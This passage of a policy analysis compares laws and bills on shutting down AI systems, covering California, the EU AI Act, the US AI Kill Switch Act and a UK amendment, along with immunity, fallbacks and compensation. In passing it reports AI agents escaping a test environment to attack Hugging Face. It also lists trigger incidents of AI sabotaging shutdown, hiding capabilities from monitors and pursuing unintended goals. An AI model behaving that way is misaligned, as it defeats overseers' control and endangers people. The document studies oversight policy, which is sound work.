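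Only the EU act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system while it runs. The others provide for ending a service or someone's right to use a system. California's act, for example, requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-made, but everyone else's copy keeps running.

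Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. The recipient must comply unless it has "good cause" to refuse. Perez doubts that a power shared by so many agencies would work in an emergency. He thinks Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns the task most completely. It requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the responsible agency can also order them to do so.

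### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100m to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. It also covered some models that other companies built from them. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative under the developer's control, but not copies that other people controlled.

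A developer carrying out a full shutdown had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It also had to write a safety protocol describing in advance when it would carry out a full shutdown, and publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed.

These two provisions could have affected lawsuits over a shutdown. A developer that stopped a model when a published condition was met could have argued that it had warned its customers. But a power company that lost service could have argued that the developer had ignored the risk to infrastructure. Victims of a disaster could have used the same protocol to argue that the developer should have stopped the model sooner.

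SB 1047 would not have provided immunity for a shutdown or compensation for customers. It would have voided contract terms that shifted liability for breaking the act onto customers, but it had no rule on suspending service. California's attorney general could have sued to enforce the act, but no official could have ordered a shutdown directly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, he agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". California's later SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. As Perez points out, neither law gives an official the power to stop the model involved.

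### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main rules on stopping AI systems apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in machinery. These rules impose duties on deployers and on providers, which are the companies that put a system on the market under their own name.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it and bring it to a halt "in a safe state" |
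| 20 | Provider | If it has reason to think the system breaks the act, correct, withdraw, disable or recall it |
| 26(5) | Deployer | If it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities |

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

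The AI Act gives no immunity to an operator that stops a system. It does protect a company that tests a system in a "regulatory sandbox", a trial under official supervision, from fines under the act if the company follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The company remains liable for any damage it causes.

Articles 20 and 26(5) still help an operator that wants to stop a system before any authority has acted, because they legally require the operator to act when it has good reason for concern. A provider that disabled a faulty system could tell its customers that EU law required it to act, and might rely on a suspension clause like Anthropic's, which covers a service that the law prohibits. But Article 20 lets the provider choose the appropriate measure, so a customer could reply that a repair would have been enough. A deployer also has to explain the shutdown to its own customers,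 and the act has no rule on those contracts.

Perez's main criticism is that the company required to stop a system may lack the knowledge or the means to do so. A deployer has to notice risks that remain even when it follows the provider's instructions, but it usually cannot inspect the model. A company that relabels or substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, even if the original developer still runs the underlying model. In that case, the new provider has to act under Article 20 without controlling the machines that run the model.

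Under the act's separate rules for general-purpose models, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach two days earlier. The sponsors also pointed to the June order against Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Perez describes the bill as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system.

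The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in the text that Lieu posted, covers AI systems developed with more than $100m of computing power. The act applies to companies that run such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500m from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could revise these definitions every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider also requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether any measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

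The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something that its developer or operator had not intended, and caused at least ten deaths or $100m of economic damage;
- the system concealed a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
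- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would have qualified. The bill exempts testing, and OpenAI's agents were being tested, but they had left the controlled environment by the time they attacked. One of the models was also unreleased, and a company might argue that the bill does not cover a model it has never offered to anyone or earned money from.

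An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify affected users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which inspectors would check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it.

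Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20m a day, and other violations up to $2m a day. For each day of disobedience, the $20m maximum would equal about 15 days' revenue for a company that earned $500m a year from its model, and about 15% of one day's revenue for a company that earned $50bn.

The bill provides no immunity or compensation and has no rule on customers' contracts. An order under the bill would still improve a company's position in court, because it could apply to every user and would require the company to notify them. The June order neither applied to every user nor required Anthropic to notify them.

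The bill would give much less help to a company that stopped a model before any incident. It requires the company to have the means to stop the model but does not authorise it to break a contract by doing so. The Secretary's rules might help, because they could be based on a graduated framework that applies once there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. A developer that followed such a framework could argue that it was acting in line with the rules, but the bill does not guarantee that the Secretary will adopt one.

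By 5 October the bill had at least eleven cosponsors from both parties and no recorded vote, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

### Britain's last-resort powers

The British proposal, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), is an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the security of essential services and data centres. It would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or of the AI systems it runs. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drew up the amendment with the campaign group ControlAI, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs, including Conservatives, signed it.

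To give the order, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a network or information system was compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that a catastrophe was reasonably likely, such as large-scale loss of life or large-scale disruption to essential services. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving the order.

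Data centres would have to install any equipment they needed to obey a shutdown order, rehearse an emergency and keep a secure channel open to the government. After a shutdown, a data centre would have to report the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before resuming operations. Failing to meet these requirements would be a criminal offence.

The amendment would let the High Court cancel or vary the government's requirements and order compensation. But the wording ties this remedy to enforcement action, such as closing premises or turning off systems when officials suspect an offence, and does not expressly extend it to the original shutdown order. A data centre that obeyed at once might have to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which English courts seldom award damages. A company that resisted could therefore have a clearer route to compensation than one that cooperated. The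 amendment gives customers no separate way to seek compensation.

The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026. MPs debated proposed additions to the bill on 16 June, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and the bill then went to the House of Lords. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power there, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. His proposal suggests that the Commons had not adopted Sobel's version. The bill was at committee stage in the Lords in late August, so neither proposal was yet law.

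Government amendments to the same bill, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would create a different power. A minister could order providers of essential services to disable a supplier's goods or facilities if their use could threaten national security, and could forbid the providers from disclosing the order. A provider that switched off an AI tool under such an order might be unable to tell customers who complained that the law had required it.

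### Protection under the four texts

| Text | Immunity for stopping | Compensation | Rule on suspending customers' contracts | Help for a voluntary stop before any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | None | None | None | Published shutdown conditions might support a defence |
| EU AI Act | None | None | None | A duty to act on the operator's own concern, for high-risk systems |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | None | None | None, unless later rules provide it |
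| UK amendment | None | The High Court may order it after enforcement action | None | None |

The EU act offers the most help to an operator that sees the danger before officials do, although it seems to have been written with product safety in mind rather than lawsuits over shutdowns. The American and British proposals would mainly help after an official had acted, which might be too late in a fast-moving incident.

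### Objections to a government switch

Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst at the American think tank R Street Institute, objects that governments could misuse a kill switch and that having one could create false confidence. Klaassen and Frazier point to uncertainty over who has the authority to order a stop.

The AI Kill Switch Act gives some support to the worry that officials could misuse shutdown orders. Three of its four triggers require no minimum harm, and one trigger, a model pursuing an unintended goal, could cover a great deal of ordinary misbehaviour. An official who disliked a developer could probably find a qualifying incident. The main safeguard is that the response must be proportionate, but the company would have to obey the order while arguing that it was disproportionate. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders.

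All four texts could create false confidence. None of them can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A British order could close a data centre in Britain but would not clearly reach a foreign model that British companies use over the internet. An AI agent usually depends on several companies' machines, and Perez found no law that coordinates a halt across them. An incomplete off switch is still useful, however, if officials know what it does not reach.

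Deciding who has authority is hardest in the United States, where several departments already have powers over AI companies. If the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered a developer to stop a model while the Pentagon had a priority order for it under the Defense Production Act, the developer could face a $20m daily penalty for continuing and prosecution for stopping. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but not the Pentagon, and it has no rule on which order prevails.

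### How a court blocked the 2010 drilling moratorium

A government's order to stop can also fail in court. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a huge oil spill. The next month the US Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling in water deeper than 500 feet, which halted work on 33 exploratory wells.

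Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supplied the rigs, sued to block the moratorium along with other companies that depended on drilling. In *Hornbeck v Salazar*, Judge Martin Feldman granted a preliminary injunction against it on 22 June, less than four weeks after it began. He held that the government had not adequately explained why the failure of one rig made every deepwater rig an imminent danger. The government's safety report had also wrongly implied that outside engineers endorsed the moratorium, and several of them objected publicly.

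An appeals court refused to suspend the injunction. Salazar then withdrew the moratorium and on 12 July issued another, which gave fuller reasons and defined its scope by equipment instead of depth. It lasted until October. Feldman held the Interior Department in contempt for its conduct after his ruling, but the appeals court reversed him in 2012 because the second moratorium had not violated the terms of the injunction.

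The plaintiffs in *Hornbeck* did not own the wells. Businesses that had built products on an AI model could similarly sue over a shutdown even if the model's developer had accepted the order, as Legion did in June. The AI Kill Switch Act lets only the company that receives the order request review, so a court would have to decide whether customers could still sue under general administrative law.

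Feldman's reasoning would make some AI shutdown orders harder to defend than others. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a serious fault in one is good evidence of a fault in all. An order to stop that model everywhere would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on all deepwater rigs. An order to stop every developer's models because one had failed would be open to the same criticism as the first moratorium. In either case, officials would need to record their technical reasons before acting, even if they had only an hour.

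### Immunity for a good-faith shutdown

Immunity from liability would address the gap that the four texts share. A statute could protect an operator that stops a system on reasonable evidence of serious danger, records its reasons and informs a regulator within a day. The immunity could cover the first two weeks of the interruption. The statute could also bar courts from ordering a restart during that period, since a customer unable to recover damages might otherwise obtain an injunction. It would also have to protect cloud hosts, which might be the only companies able to stop an agent.

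A developer could misuse such a law by presenting a commercial decision as a safety measure. It could cut off a customer that was about to become a competitor, or drop an unprofitable product without paying for the broken contracts. American courts have faced a similar problem with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which gives immunity to companies that provide tools for blocking material they consider objectionable. The security company Malwarebytes relied on it after its software flagged a rival's programs as unwanted. In *Enigma v Malwarebytes* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the immunity did not cover blocking a competitor's software to suppress competition.

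A court can examine motive in the same way after an AI shutdown, but operators who expect a long trial over motive would still have some of the fear that immunity should remove. An objective test would be quicker to apply. The court would ask whether the evidence the operator had at the time could have led a competent engineer to stop the system. An operator that withdrew a model from everyone would usually pass this test more easily than one that cut off a single rival.

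As *Gantner* suggests, the immunity should not excuse the careless training that made a shutdown necessary. It also should not cover reckless methods of shutting down. For example, an operator that had time to warn a hospital before cutting it off, but did not, should remain liable to injured patients, even if its customers could not sue over lost business.

### Suspension clauses and fallbacks

A legislature could instead write a right of suspension into every contract for an AI service. This would protect small developers that never negotiated such a clause, and customers would have notice before signing that a dangerous model might be suspended. The right would not affect claims by people outside the contract. A supplier could also abuse it by threatening a "safety" suspension during a dispute over price. Giving customers a refund for the lost time and a right to leave without penalty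 would make the threat less profitable.

Fallbacks reduce the damage from a shutdown. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) noted that the AI Kill Switch Act raises concerns about continuity for businesses. The bill lists moving to a backup system only as something for the Secretary to consider. Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without the AI, such as sorting emergency patients or authorising payments, at a level set by each sector's rules.

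In the earlier worked example, stopping the system would cost the company $25m and leaving it on would cost $10m. If a fallback halved both the lost business and the expected damages, stopping would cost $12.5m, and the company would still keep the system running. If the company also had immunity from the remaining $5m in expected damages, stopping would cost $7.5m, and the company would stop the system.

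The example leaves out the cost of the fallback, which would fall largely on customers. A hospital would have to keep staff practiced in the work the AI normally does, and small hospitals would find this hardest to afford. Some hospitals would be tempted to satisfy the rule on paper by naming a second AI model as their fallback. That model would fail along with the first if both ran on the same cloud host or shared the same fault. A regulator would therefore have to test fallbacks by switching the main system off for a few hours. Large suppliers might also lobby for standards that only their own backup products could meet.

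### Rules for restarting

The AI Kill Switch Act has no procedure for restarting a system. Perez proposes that every emergency order expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. Each order would also state the conditions for restarting and name who may certify that the company has met them.

Expiry dates do not prevent abuse on their own, because officials can renew an order repeatedly, as the US Department of Energy did with the Michigan coal plant. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would help, as would requiring a judge to approve any extension beyond, say, 30 days.

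Restart rules can also discourage operators from stopping their systems voluntarily. Suppose an operator loses $1m for each day its system is off and expects to fix a fault in six hours. Stopping would cost it $250,000. If the law required official permission to restart and the review took 18 days, stopping would cost $18m, and the operator would have a strong reason to attempt the repair while the system was running. A better rule would let an operator that had stopped voluntarily restart on its own responsibility after filing a report, and require official permission only for systems that an authority had ordered off. The British amendment makes a similar distinction by requiring a post-mortem only after ministers use their powers.

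Some researchers propose a more radical design, in which AI chips would stop working unless someone regularly renewed their licence. No one would then have to decide to switch the chips off, though a customer could still sue a supplier that had let a licence lapse. Whoever issued the licences would also gain enormous power over the industry.

### Compensation for customers

Compensation would make a shutdown fairer to customers who did nothing wrong and give them less reason to seek an injunction. Its effect on the decision to shut down depends on who pays. If the operator pays, stopping becomes more expensive, which weakens the incentive that immunity creates. If the government pays only for the shutdowns it orders, an operator may wait for an order instead of acting on its own evidence, and officials might hesitate to issue an order that would be expensive.

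Animal-disease law has dealt with a similar problem. The US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for poultry it destroys to contain bird flu, partly so that they will report outbreaks early. Payment can weaken the incentive to prevent infection, and in December 2024 the department began requiring some farms to pass a biosecurity audit to qualify for future payments.

A fund for AI shutdowns could work the same way. Developers would pay into it, and customers could claim a capped share of their losses whether the developer or the government had stopped the system. Only customers that had maintained a working fallback would qualify, which would discourage them from relying on the fund alone. The cap would matter because a widely used model could have millions of business users. If a million of them each claimed $1,000, a single shutdown would cost the fund $1bn.
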